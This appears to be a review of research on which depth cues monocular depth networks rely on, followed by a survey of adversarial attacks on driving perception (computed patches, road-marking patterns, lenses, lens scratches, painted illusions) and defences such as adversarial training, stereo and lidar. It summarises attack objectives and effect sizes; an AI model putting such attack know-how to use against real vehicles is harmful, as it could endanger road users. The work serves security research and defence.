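Van Dijk and de Croon chose the cues they wanted to test. In *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hu, Zhang and Okatani, 2019), the experimenters instead searched for the parts of an image that a network needs most. For an image I and a depth network N, they looked for a mask M that solves

$$\min_M \; \ell\big(N(I),\,N(I\otimes M)\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i$$

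The mask gives each of the n pixels a value from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept). The term ℓ measures how much the depth map changes when the network receives only the masked image. The other term penalises keeping many pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Directly optimising each mask produced noisy results, so the team trained another network to produce the masks.

On NYU Depth V2, a widely used set of indoor scenes, masks that kept 92% of the pixels barely changed one network's error. Masks that kept 36% raised its root-mean-square error from 0.555 to 0.758, an increase of more than a third. Hu and colleagues describe accuracy from a sparse set of pixels as similar to accuracy from the whole image, which overstates the results for the sparser masks. The network still estimated depth better with the masks than with only the pixels on ordinary edges.

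The networks relied on some edges much more than others, and contrast did not explain the difference. One mask omitted a strong edge at the bottom of a cabinet but kept a weaker one where the cabinet met the wall. In a road scene, another mask kept a guard rail but omitted a white line. Masks for driving scenes almost always included the area around the vanishing point, where the sides of the road converge. That area may reveal the geometry of the scene, but training may also have increased its importance because errors in metres tend to be largest for distant points.

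The masks often included the inside of objects, especially small ones. Hu and colleagues conjecture that the networks recognise objects and use their size to estimate distance. This would differ from what van Dijk and de Croon found, but the two studies tested different networks, and a mask only shows where useful information is. The inside of a chair might help because it reveals the chair's size, or because it shows which pixels belong to the same object. Distinguishing these explanations would require changing the chair's size while keeping its position fixed.

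### Testing size, colour, texture and edges separately

In *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023), Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues tried to isolate relative size as a depth cue. They made 23,800 images of black cylinders at various distances against a white background and tested versions of three depth networks, DenseDepth, Monodepth2 and MiDaS. On average, about 77% of the estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The three earliest versions of MiDaS averaged 85%. DenseDepth did well after training on indoor scenes but was among the worst after training on KITTI, so the training data seem to affect accuracy here too.

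The percentages probably overstate how well the networks use size. Before scoring, the team adjusted each depth map by the scale and shift that best fitted the true depths. Suppose an image contains two cylinders at 10 and 20 metres, and a network gives them values of 3 and 3.1. Multiplying by 100 and subtracting 290 turns these values into 10 and 20. A network that responds very weakly to size could therefore get a nearly perfect score on an image with two objects. Arampatzakis and colleagues call their study preliminary and conclude only that MiDaS may partly learn the cue.

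Wu, Heng and colleagues (2023), in *Depth Insight*, used NYU Depth V2 to train a separate network on each kind of information. They isolated colour and saturation by scrambling the layout of the image, and scrambled the true depth map to match. They isolated local texture by cutting the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffling them. For shape, they used an edge map.

| Information available to the network | Estimates within a factor of 1.25 |
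|---|---|
| Original photograph | 98.1% |
| Edge map | 96.5% |
| Shuffled squares | 50.0% |
| Scrambled colour image | 43.5% |
| Scrambled saturation | 36.9% |
| Scrambled greyscale image | 36.1% |

Edges alone were therefore almost enough for estimating depth in these indoor scenes. But an edge map contains the height of each object, its ground contact point and the converging lines of the room, so the result is not evidence for the size rule over the position rule. Accuracy on the shuffled images rose from 50.0% with squares 16 pixels wide to 93.1% with squares 128 pixels wide. Wu and colleagues note that the larger squares contain parts of shapes as well as texture.

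Each network in this experiment learned to use its input as well as it could, so the experiment measures how much depth information edges or colour can provide. A network trained on normal photographs may depend on other cues. MonoDepth, for example, hardly used the height of a car, although that cue was available in its training images.

### Reading cues out of a network

Experimenters can also look for cues inside existing models. Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, examined 20 large vision models with probes, which are small networks trained to read particular information from a larger model's internal values. The larger model itself stays unchanged. They designed a task for each of six cues:

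| Cue | Task for the probe |
|---|---|
| Height in the image | Find the horizon |
| Light and shadow | Decide whether a shadow belongs to an object |
| Occlusion | Decide whether something partly hides an object |
| Perspective | Find the vanishing point |
| Size | Decide which of two objects is larger in reality |
| Texture gradient | Decide which region of a textured surface is nearer |

Depth Anything V2, a widely used depth network, had the best average score. DINOv2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion were in the top five, although neither was trained on measured depths, and CLIP came last. No model did consistently well on all six tasks. Models that scored well also tended to support more accurate depth estimates. Scores had little relation to ImageNet accuracy, which makes it less likely that the benchmark only measures how good a model is overall.

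Danier and colleagues say that models may use these cues to infer depth. The word "may" is needed because a model can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. Suppose a network stores both the apparent height of a car, h, and the position of its contact point, y, but calculates distance only from y. A probe could read h perfectly, yet changing h would leave the estimated distance the same, as it did in the pasted-car experiment.

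Because a probe is trained on the task, it may also combine simple features into an answer that the original model never calculates. Researchers therefore use control tasks to check how much a probe could learn by itself. Danier and colleagues replaced the model's features with plain image coordinates to check that the objects' locations alone were not enough to solve the tasks. A test like this helps to show that the information comes from the model, but it does not show that the model uses that information.

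Danier and colleagues point out that a model may contain information about a depth cue even when its depth map violates that cue, because the information may have too little influence on the output.

### Available information and wrong answers

In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked 11 vision-language models which of two objects was closer. In some computer-generated scenes, apparent size or vertical position suggested that the wrong object was closer. When both cues agreed with the true depth, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 94.4% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 50.2% when size was misleading and 42.8% when vertical position was misleading. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B got only 7.4% right when vertical position was misleading.

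Misleading position reduced accuracy more than misleading size in 8 of the 11 models, perhaps because position is a more reliable cue to distance in ordinary pictures. In the photographs the team used, the lower object was closer in 76.3% of pairs that differed clearly in vertical position, and the larger object was closer in 58.1% of pairs that differed clearly in size.

Zou and Marttinen then trained a probe on scenes in which neither size nor position predicted depth. They applied it to the parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's internal representation that corresponded to the two objects. When vertical position was misleading, the probe identified the closer object 99.0% of the time, while the model answered correctly 42.8% of the time. The representation therefore contained the correct depth order in nearly every case, but the model often gave the answer that matched the misleading cue.

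To test whether the depth information could affect the answer, the researchers changed the internal values for the two objects in opposite directions, strengthening whatever depth order the probe had read. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4% on scenes with misleading position, and from 50.2% to 90.8% on scenes with misleading size. The method had much less effect on some other models. With Gemma-4-31B, it improved accuracy on computer-generated scenes but lowered it on photographs. These interventions are stronger evidence than a probe alone because they show that changing the depth information can change the answer, at least in some models.

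*Why Far Looks Up* (2026) also finds that vision-language models tend to treat objects higher in the picture as farther away, even when they are nearer. *CueClash* (2026) extends conflict tests to comparisons of size, contact and alignment between objects at different depths. It reports that the strongest models preserve most of the depth order but compress the distances.

### Evidence on current depth networks

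The vision-language results do not necessarily apply to networks that produce depth maps, which train directly on depth. A vision-language model has to turn what it has encoded into words, and some of that information may lose its influence on the answer in the process.

Current depth networks were also trained on different data from the early driving networks. According to *Depth Anything with Any Prior* (2025), MiDaS combined several datasets, the first Depth Anything added a very large number of unlabelled images, and Depth Anything V2 added precise synthetic ones. A fixed horizon and a dark shadow should be less dependable cues across such varied cameras and scenes. It is reasonable to expect these networks to use a wider range of cues, as DPT seems to, but that needs testing.

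No published experiment appears to put apparent size in conflict with position in the Depth Anything family. The closest is probably *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs via Depth Ordering Task* (Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2026), which isolates cues but doesn't put them in conflict. Each scene contains five similar objects, one of which differs from the others in both size and distance. From the starting viewpoint, these differences cancel out, so all five appear equally far away. The team then introduced one or two cues, for instance by raising the camera or adding haze.

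Depth Anything V2 ordered the objects more accurately than the 12 vision-language models, whose accuracy ranged from 47% to 56%, where chance is 50%. The comparison was not entirely equal, because the experimenters used the objects' exact outlines to read Depth Anything V2's depth map, while the vision-language models had to find a marked object and answer a question. The vision-language models included GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which are no longer current. Depth Anything V2's result shows that it can use at least some of these cues when little else is available, but not which cue it would follow if they conflicted.

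In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) tested common explanations for the errors of eight depth networks, including three sizes of Depth Anything V2. On NYU Depth V2, after adjustment for scale and shift, the smallest Depth Anything V2 model had 97.3% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The remaining errors formed 6,325 regions in 654 images. The team built a program that assigned likely causes to such regions, including a lack of texture, a reflection or the boundary of an object.

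Many of these explanations failed when checked. Regions labelled as lacking texture contained 65.2% of the failing pixels, but the label matched independent annotations little better than chance. Those annotations were a rough test because they used walls and ceilings to represent surfaces without texture. Five people also judged 300 of the regions without seeing the program's labels, and their judgments agreed with the labels no more than chance would predict.

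Ali and colleagues also edited the images to weaken the supposed cause, for example by adding texture to a plain surface or brightening a dark area. They compared each edited region with a similar one without the label. Only one of four such tests supported its explanation, and the team treats that result as exploratory because they had changed the controls after an earlier test found no effect. The tests show that a plausible explanation of a depth error can easily be wrong, though they did not involve conflicts between depth cues.

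A network's similarity to human judgements is also only partial evidence of which cues it uses. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) finds that some depth networks partly reproduce the errors people make when estimating depth, even after allowing for differences in overall scale and shift. These shared errors could come from shared cues, but different calculations could also produce them. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that three-dimensional illusions, such as flat pictures that look like deep scenes, consistently mislead current depth networks. Such pictures usually contain several depth cues, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the error.

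Repeating the pasted-car experiment on Depth Anything V2 would be fairly simple. Because the network returns relative depth, the experimenter would first use the measured depths of the unedited scene to set the scale and shift, then use these to convert the output for the pasted car into metres. In the earlier example, an estimate near 40 metres would indicate that the network relies on position, one near 20 metres that it relies on size, and one in between that it combines the two. Repeating the test with different backgrounds and types of object would show whether the balance between the two cues depends on the scene.

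## Attacks on distance estimates

Van Dijk and de Croon changed a network's distance estimates by moving cars around in photographs. An attacker can instead have a computer search for the change to a scene that shifts the estimate most. Most of these attacks share one objective. Let I be a photograph of a scene and p a pattern. A_t(I, p) is the photograph with the pattern added under conditions t, such as the viewpoint, the size of the pattern and the lighting. If D_i is the network's distance estimate at pixel i, R_t is the region the attacker wants to affect, and d* is the false distance, the computer looks for the pattern that solves

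$$\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{I,t}\left[\frac{1}{|R_t|}\sum_{i\in R_t}\Big|D_i\big(A_t(I,p)\big)-d^{*}\Big|\right]$$

The pattern should bring the estimate as close as possible to the false distance, on average over many scenes, viewpoints and lighting conditions. This averaging favours patterns that keep working as a car approaches. A pattern that shifts the estimate by 20 metres from one viewpoint and not at all from four others has an average effect of 4 metres, so the search would select one that shifts it by 6 metres from all five instead.

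*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) used nearly this objective, with false distances of 3 and 150 metres. Later attacks changed the kind of pattern, the region or the search method. Their designers often name a depth cue that the attack is supposed to disturb, but a large error does not by itself show that disturbing that cue caused it.

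### Perspective

*π-Jack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used ordinary objects instead of a computed pattern. The attack adds an object such as a ladder, a barrier pole or a clump of grass to a street scene. A computer searches for the position and orientation that most change the network's depth estimate for a target, such as a tree, making it either nearer or farther. The search requires the network's depth maps but not its weights.

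Zheng and colleagues argue that the attack works because depth networks rely heavily on perspective. As preliminary validation, they present saliency maps for two driving scenes, made with the depth network Monodepth2. Each map shows how strongly the depth estimate for a target responds to a small change at each pixel. For a road sign, the most influential areas were the pavement and the distant trees along the horizon. For a car, they were the road and a building beside it. Roads and buildings contain converging lines, but the road also contains the point where the car touches the ground, and a saliency map does not show which property of an area matters.

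Zheng and colleagues also define perspective broadly, as the properties of geometry and texture that change with distance, including apparent size, texture gradients and height in the image. Almost any successful attack would fit this definition. They worked out their more detailed explanations afterwards, by examining the altered depth maps. In one real scene, a traffic sign hid the base of a tree, and the network placed the tree farther away. The researchers describe this as a disruption of perspective, but the position rule gives a simpler explanation. With the base hidden, the lowest visible part of the trunk is higher in the image, which implies a greater distance.

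In another scene, a clump of grass made a distant bush seem much nearer although the two did not touch in the image, so a hidden contact point cannot explain every case. The team suggests that similar textures or lines lead the network to link the object with the target. A direct test would keep the object's position and outline fixed and change only its texture or internal lines.

Rendering objects into photographs from the KITTI driving dataset changed the estimated depth of the target by 14.75 metres on average. Some of that change may be correct, because the measure covers the whole target region. If a ladder hides part of a tree, the correct distance there is shorter. But obstruction is unlikely to explain the whole change, since the size of the added object was not strongly related to the effect.

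### The road in front of an object

In *Beware of Road Markings*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating what their attack depends on. They computed a pattern that resembles a road marking and placed it on the road between the camera and an obstacle. They averaged over different obstacles when searching for the pattern, so the same one could affect distance estimates for a car, a pedestrian or a roadblock.

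The team first made saliency maps for eight depth networks, three convolutional and five based on vision transformers. In all eight, the depth estimate for an object responded strongly to the road near it, even when a gap separated the two. The team then tested whether a pattern's location mattered by computing patterns of similar size for three places. The table shows how much each pattern increased Monodepth2's depth estimate for the obstacle.

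| Obstacle | Pattern on the road | Pattern above the obstacle | Pattern beside the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 243% | 27% | 21% |
| Car | 187% | 41% | 29% |
| Roadblock | 316% | 51% | 43% |

The pattern on the road had about 4 to 11 times the effect of the others. This is good evidence that Monodepth2, the only network in the comparison, is especially sensitive to that part of the image, but it does not show what information the network gets from the road. Liu and colleagues suggest that the lane's converging edges convey perspective and that its constant width helps the network estimate the size of objects.

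The ground contact point may also help explain why the attack works. The pattern's upper edge met the obstacle's lower edge, where van Dijk and de Croon found that a dark edge strongly affects the distance estimate. When Liu and colleagues moved the obstacle up by as much as 20 pixels, leaving a gap, the attack weakened against MiDaS and Depth Anything but remained fairly effective against a third network, GLPN. The contact point may therefore matter more in some networks than in others, although the greater distance between pattern and obstacle could also explain the decline.

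The patterns hardly transferred to networks other than the one they were computed for. They changed those networks' estimates by between −7% and +1% on average, and three standard methods for improving transfer made little difference. The networks are probably all sensitive to the same place but to different patterns there, because a pattern that worked by imitating a road feature they all process in the same way should have had some effect on the others.

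The objects in π-Jack transferred much better. When Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested scenes designed for Monodepth2 on two other networks, the average effect fell by only 2 metres on one and 3 metres on the other. This fits the idea that the networks use a shared cue, but all three had learned to estimate depth in similar ways, so the result is weaker evidence than similar transfer among Liu and colleagues' eight networks would have been.

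Across those eight networks, the road pattern increased the estimated depth of obstacles by 151% on average, with increases ranging from 31% for MiDaS to 449% for DPT. Liu and colleagues translate the average to mean that an obstacle 12 metres away would appear to be 30 metres away. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that a network's output is proportional to distance, whereas these networks return relative depth, which can include an arbitrary shift. For example, a rise from 10 to 20 is an increase of 100%, but adding 10 to both values makes it a rise from 20 to 30, or 50%.

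### Patterns on the object itself

Yamanaka and colleagues placed their patterns in the region whose depth they wanted to change. They attacked two networks, one by Guo and others and one by Lee and others. The Guo network's estimates moved close to the intended false distance of 3 or 150 metres. The Lee network was harder to mislead. A printed pattern meant to look 150 metres away had almost no effect near the bottom of the image, but near the top it brought the estimate closer to that distance.

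Yamanaka and colleagues attribute this to the second network's reliance on vertical position to judge distance. The network would judge anything near the bottom of a driving photograph to be close, which would work against a pattern computed to look far away. The explanation fits the evidence on other depth networks, but it is based on a few example photographs rather than a controlled comparison of positions.

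The team also examined which parts of the image contributed to the first network's estimate for the region. The contributions came from a wide area around the region when there was no pattern, but mostly from the pattern itself when there was one. This suggests that the pattern overrides the evidence from the surroundings. It does not show that the pattern would look near or distant to a person, and two patterns that looked alike to people could affect the network quite differently.

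In *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022) aimed to change the estimated depth of a whole vehicle with a patch covering a ninth of its rear. They searched for a patch that looked like dirt or rust and made the estimated distance as large as possible. In edited photographs with the vehicle 7 metres away, the average error was 16.84 metres for Monodepth2, 15.23 for DepthHints and 6.31 for ManyDepth. Averaging over changes in size, rotation and lighting during the search increased the effect on Monodepth2 by about 41%.

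The size of the error depended heavily on the patch's position. The team divided the vehicle's rear into nine equal regions and computed a patch for each. Monodepth2's average error ranged from 3.23 metres in the least effective region to 14.95 metres in the most effective. The effect also spread beyond the patch, which indicates that the network uses information from one part of a vehicle to estimate the depth of another. The experiment didn't identify that information. Even when a patch is disguised as rust, the network may respond to barely visible details unrelated to rust.

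In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) covered an entire vehicle with a repeating pattern so that the attack would work from any side. As a control, they also tested a vehicle covered in random colours. The table gives the average change in estimated depth in a driving simulator for two networks, Monodepth2 and Robustdepth, the second of which was trained on simulated bad weather.

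| Surface of the vehicle | Monodepth2 | Robustdepth |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.25 m | 0.13 m |
| Random colours | 3.07 m | 0.24 m |
| Computed pattern | 12.75 m | 2.24 m |

Strange paint alone accounts for only a small part of the effect on Monodepth2. Most of the effect depends on details of the surface pattern that the search found, since the car's shape and position do not change. This does not show that the network uses texture as a depth cue. An experimenter could test for reliance on the texture gradient by putting an ordinary pattern, such as tiles, on the car and varying only the size of the tiles.

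### Magnification

An attacker can also change the camera instead of the scene. In *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of an extra lens in front of a car's camera. A lens that enlarges the image makes objects seem nearer, and one that shrinks it makes them seem farther away. The attack requires physical access to the camera but no knowledge of the network.

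The example car from the previous section shows how this works. It is 1.5 metres high and 20 metres from a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels, so it appears 54 pixels tall. A lens that magnifies the image by 1.25 makes it 67.5 pixels tall. If the network's calculation still assumes the original focal length, the size rule gives

$$Z = \frac{720 \times 1.5}{67.5} = 16 \text{ metres}$$

The position rule gives the same answer. If the camera is level and the lens enlarges the image around its centre, the horizon stays where it is. The car's ground contact point moves from 59.4 to 74.25 pixels below the horizon, so the estimated distance is 720 × 1.65 / 74.25 = 16 metres. In general, magnification by m divides the estimated distance by m. The lens has in effect raised the focal length to 900 pixels, and using 900 in either formula gives the correct distance of 20 metres.

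The mistake therefore comes from an outdated assumption about the camera. A lens that covers the whole view cannot show which depth cue a network uses. Zhou and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to apparent size, but the four networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested did not respond to size when position stayed fixed. For networks like those, the change in position is the more likely cause.

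A lens that covers only part of the view could make the two cues give different distances. Suppose it enlarges the example car around the car's centre. The car is again 67.5 pixels tall, but its contact point is now 66.15 pixels below the horizon. The size rule still gives 16 metres, while the position rule gives about 18.

Zhou and colleagues tested three depth networks with a smartphone camera and a prototype autonomous vehicle. They report average error rates for estimated depth of 11.48% with concave lenses, which shrink the image, and 29.84% with convex ones. The concave lens may be more dangerous despite its smaller error, because it makes a car seem farther away than it is, which can delay braking.

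### Scratches and streaks of light

A scratch on a lens usually has little visible effect, but it can turn a bright light into a long streak. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could choose a scratch whose streaks change a depth estimate in a particular direction. The attacker has less control than with a printed pattern, because the scratch stays fixed and the streak appears only when a compact light source, such as a headlight or a reflection of the sun, shines on the damaged area.

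He and colleagues used the output of a substitute network to search for scratches that would work over a sequence of video frames. The largest shifts they reported for vehicles in nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, were 32% nearer and 36% farther away. For a car at 20 metres, those shifts would give estimates of 13.6 and 27.2 metres.

He and colleagues explain the effect by saying that a streak can disturb object outlines, contrast, shading and the relation between an object and the ground. All of these could affect a depth estimate, and one streak can change several at once. The explanation is plausible, but they give no evidence that any particular cue is responsible. A follow-up could draw the same streak across different parts of a car, such as its roof and the shadow beneath it, and compare the errors.

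When the streak comes from the target's own headlights, it moves with the target from frame to frame. An observer might mistake the scratch and the streak for ordinary wear. Accidental scratches might therefore cause depth errors too, although a scratch chosen to mislead a network should have a larger effect than a random one.

### Edited images, models and real vehicles

The strength of the evidence depends on where a team tested its attack. The table's figures in metres are average errors or changes in estimated distance. The attacks used different networks, objects and distances, so the figures can't be used to rank the attacks.

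| Attack | Edited photographs or simulator | Scale model | Full-size scene or real camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patches (Yamanaka and colleagues) | Estimates moved towards 3 or 150 m, mainly in one network | Not used | Similar results, with no average reported |
| Patch on a vehicle (Cheng and colleagues) | 6.31 to 16.84 m | Not used | 7.77 m on three driving routes |
| Pattern over a whole car (Zheng, Lin and colleagues) | 12.75 m | 10.21 m outdoors, 10.67 m indoors | Not used |
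| Road marking (Liu and colleagues) | 151% increase | 109% increase | Not used |
| Ordinary object (Zheng, Hu and colleagues) | 14.75 m | Not used | 10.14 m in 200 scenes |
| Extra lens (Zhou and colleagues) | Simulated as well | Not used | Average error rates of 11.48% and 29.84% |
| Scratched lens (He and colleagues) | Up to 32% nearer or 36% farther | Not used | Errors well above normal variation |

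The effect was generally smaller in physical tests than in edited photographs. For the road marking, the fairest comparison is Monodepth2 with a car as the obstacle, where the increase was 187% in edited photographs and 109% with a model car. For ordinary objects, the average change was about 31% smaller in real scenes than in edited ones. Zheng, Hu and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of real scenes may explain the difference.

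Some experiments used scale models. Liu and colleagues used a printed road and cars at about 1:50, and Zheng, Lin and colleagues used cars at 1:24. A 1:24 model half a metre from the camera covers the same part of the image as a full-size car at 12 metres. The reported error of over 10 metres is therefore on the network's own scale and doesn't correspond to 10 metres in the room. These experiments show that a pattern can still mislead a network after being printed and photographed, but not how well it would work on a full-size car at driving distances.

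Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from the road. They filmed a real vehicle with and without the patch on three routes, in varying light, while driving straight and around turns. The average depth error was 0.64 metres without the patch and 7.77 metres with it. They converted the depth maps into three-dimensional points and ran a detector on them. The detector found the vehicle in 90.70% of 1,291 frames without the patch and 5.16% of 1,278 frames with it. They compared the patched vehicle with a clean one, so the results don't show how much a similar patch of real dirt would have affected the detector.

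These tests used published research networks, not a manufacturer's complete driving system. Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested the effects on driving, but only in a simulator. Without other traffic, their simulated car changed lanes improperly in 63.4% of runs and braked abruptly in 55.0%. With traffic, it hit another vehicle or a pedestrian in 42.4% of runs. All these rates were zero without the attack. The results show how a depth error can lead to driving errors in one program, but the rates depend on the simulated roads and on how that program uses depth.

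### Filtering images and retraining networks

A simple defence is to filter each image before the network receives it, in the hope of removing the harmful details. Cheng and colleagues tried five filters: JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels, median blur, random noise, and an autoencoder, which is a network that reconstructs its input. With four of them, the attack still caused average errors of over 5 metres. Median blur reduced the effect of the attack but made the estimates for an ordinary vehicle much worse. Mild filtering was unlikely to stop the patch, because it had been optimised to survive changes in size and lighting.

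Zheng, Hu and colleagues tried two versions of adversarial training, using 100 effective object placements as examples. In the first, the misleading object appeared throughout a video sequence. The second used a method published by Zhiyuan Cheng and others in 2023 and inserted the object into only the later of two frames. The networks in this experiment are trained by checking whether their depth estimates for one frame are consistent with another frame. If the object is in both frames, a wrong estimate can still pass this check. Inserting the object into only one frame avoids this problem.

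| Network | Effect before adversarial training | Object in all frames | Object in the later frame only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 14.75 m | 13.87 m | 12.33 m |
| DepthHints | 12.82 m | 10.93 m | 9.91 m |
| ManyDepth | 11.30 m | 9.61 m | 8.72 m |

The better method reduced the effect by 16% to 23%, but the average shift was still more than 8 metres in every network. Zheng, Hu and colleagues blame the small number of training examples, which could not cover every place where an object might mislead a network. More examples might help, but the table does not show how many would be enough.

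The computed car pattern changed Robustdepth's estimates by 2.24 metres, less than a fifth of its effect on Monodepth2. Robustdepth's developers trained it to give accurate depth in simulated rain, fog and other difficult conditions, not to resist attacks. Zheng, Lin and colleagues credit this training for the difference. The explanation is reasonable, but a proper test would compare two copies of the same network, one trained with simulated weather and one without. A network that resists a pattern on a car may also still be vulnerable to a lens, which changes the geometry of the image instead of adding unusual details.

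### Motion, a second camera and lidar

A moving car has information about distance that a single photograph lacks. Suppose it travels s metres towards a stationary object, whose height in the image grows from h₁ to h₂. The object's distance at the start was

$$Z = \frac{s\,h_2}{h_2-h_1}$$

This formula does not use the focal length, so in principle the calculation could expose a lens attack. If the car moves 2 metres towards the vehicle in the magnification example, the vehicle's height grows from 67.5 to 75 pixels. The formula gives 2 × 75 / 7.5 = 20 metres, which conflicts with the estimate of 16. However, the result is very sensitive to small measurement errors. If the first height is measured as 68.5 pixels, one pixel too high, the result becomes 23 metres. The method also requires knowing how the other vehicle is moving.

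Two cameras side by side can measure distance by triangulation. With a separation of B metres between them, a point that appears d pixels apart in the two images is at distance

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

This shift, d, is the disparity. With f = 720 and B = 0.5, an object 20 metres away has a disparity of 18 pixels. A printed pattern on the object should have the same disparity as the rest of its surface, so a system that matches the two images correctly would still place it at 20 metres. Stereo is therefore a sensible defence against patterns that exploit pictorial depth cues.

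Stereo systems depend on correct matching, however, which an attacker can also disrupt. DoubleStar, an earlier attack that He and colleagues describe, directs two bright light sources at a pair of cameras to create a false disparity. If the system matched a bright spot in one image with a different spot 72 pixels away in the other, the formula would place an obstacle at 5 metres, even if the road was empty. Zhou and colleagues also describe the attack as a way to inject a fake obstacle's depth.

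A second camera would not necessarily expose a lens attack either. If identical lenses magnified both images by 1.25, the disparity in the example would grow from 18 to 22.5 pixels, and triangulation would give 16 metres, the same as the monocular estimate. A lens on only one camera would be easier to detect, because objects would be different sizes in the two images.

Lidar avoids these problems because it measures distance by timing reflected pulses of light. A printed pattern or a lens on the camera should not affect that measurement. Zheng, Hu and colleagues suggest combining the camera with lidar or radar, but they did not test how much this would weaken their attack. They also note that the combination adds cost, that the sensors are difficult to align, and that some manufacturers use only cameras.

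A car with several sensors needs a rule for when they disagree. If lidar gives 12 metres and the camera gives 30, acting on the shorter distance prevents late braking. But the same rule would make the car brake for no reason when an attack makes a distant building look near. Zhou and colleagues mention that their lens attack could cause hard braking even when the car has other sensors. Attackers can also send false signals to lidar, and He and colleagues cite an attack in which 3D-printed objects misled a system that combined a camera with lidar.

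## Painted scenes that fool depth models

A painted depth illusion is a flat picture that looks three-dimensional from a suitable viewpoint. It relies on cues that people also use, whereas a computed patch on the back of a van may look like rust or random noise to a passer-by. A good mural combines perspective, apparent size, shading and occlusion, while a line drawing such as the Ponzo illusion contains only one or two of these cues.

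### How a flat picture imitates depth

Suppose a painter wants a wall to look like an open road to a viewer standing W metres in front of it. A point on the imaginary road is Z metres from the viewer and X metres to the right. The line of sight to that point crosses the wall XW/Z metres to the right, so the painter marks it there. By the camera formula from earlier, the mark appears in the image at

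$$\frac{f\,(XW/Z)}{W} = \frac{fX}{Z}$$

which is exactly where the real point would appear. Heights work the same way. The painting therefore reproduces every cue that depends on outlines, including converging lines, apparent size and height in the image. The painter adds shading by copying the brightness of each surface, and occlusion by leaving out whatever a nearer object would hide.

Pavement art uses the same geometry on the ground. Suppose a painted box should appear 0.8 metres high and 4 metres away to a viewer whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground. The viewer's line of sight over the top of a real box that size would meet the ground 8 metres away, so the artist stretches the front of the painted box across the pavement from 4 to 8 metres. It looks upright only from near the intended viewing position.

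If a painting is perfect and fills the frame, a single photograph contains no evidence that it is flat, so a depth network can only return the more likely scene, which is usually a real road rather than a painted one. Real pictures usually show some evidence of being flat, but networks may not use it. *Playing for Depth* (2018) observed that most models had trouble treating a poster on a wall as flat.

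### What reveals the surface

Movement is often the easiest way to expose a painting. Suppose a car is 40 metres from a wall, and a truck painted on the wall looks 80 metres away. After the car drives 20 metres towards the wall, the painted truck is twice as tall in the camera image. A real truck would be only a third taller, because its distance would have fallen from 80 to 60 metres.

Two viewpoints provide similar evidence without movement. With the stereo cameras from the previous section (f = 720 pixels, half a metre apart), the painted truck has a disparity of 9 pixels, while a real one would have 4.5. Human eyes are about 6.5 centimetres apart, so the difference is roughly an eighth as large for them. Focus can also show that the whole picture is at one distance, but only at close range.

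Even a single photograph may contain signs that a scene is painted on a wall, such as a visible edge, a painted road that doesn't quite meet the real one, or a real shadow across the painted sky. Lidar does not need these signs because its pulses reflect off the wall itself.

Raised objects can also look flat when they are arranged to be seen from a single viewpoint. In an experiment in *Certified Control* (2021), researchers laid one strip of tape on the ground and another on a raised platform so that they looked like an ordinary pair of lane lines from the car's camera. A program that compared the lines with lidar measurements correctly rejected them because one was not on the ground.

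### Depth from one image, several images and stereo

For *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues collected almost 3,000 scenes and nearly 180,000 images. The images show five kinds of illusion: paintings on walls or floors, pictures on paper, videos on screens, holograms, and mirrors or other reflective surfaces. Most of the training images come from web videos. The team used Depth Anything V2 to estimate their depth, then replaced the false depth in each illusion with a plane fitted to the surface around it.

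The test set is much smaller, with 617 images of 72 real scenes, but it has depths measured by a lidar camera. It covers only paintings, pictures and screens, so the team used an existing dataset, Booster, to test transparent and reflective objects. The table gives the share of pixels whose disparity was wrong by more than 5 pixels. For single-image networks, the team first adjusted the scale and shift of their predictions to fit the measured depths.

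| Method | Input | Paintings, pictures and screens | Transparent regions in Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 30.6% | 50.9% |
| Metric3D | One image | 40.4% | 47.6% |
| Depth Pro | One image | 24.7% | 40.4% |
| DUSt3R | Several views | 36.6% | 50.2% |
| VGGT | Several views | 37.2% | 55.8% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 3.0% | 47.5% |
| Selective-RAFT | Stereo pair | 2.6% | 49.6% |
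| MochaStereo | Stereo pair | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| The team's combined method | Stereo pair | 3.6% | 36.5% |

The abstract says that the illusions fooled all these types of method, but ordinary stereo did well on the flat pictures. *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) attributes stereo's success to the printed texture looking consistent from both cameras. DUSt3R and VGGT also had more than one view, yet they did about as badly as the single-image networks. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards the depth suggested by each image alone.

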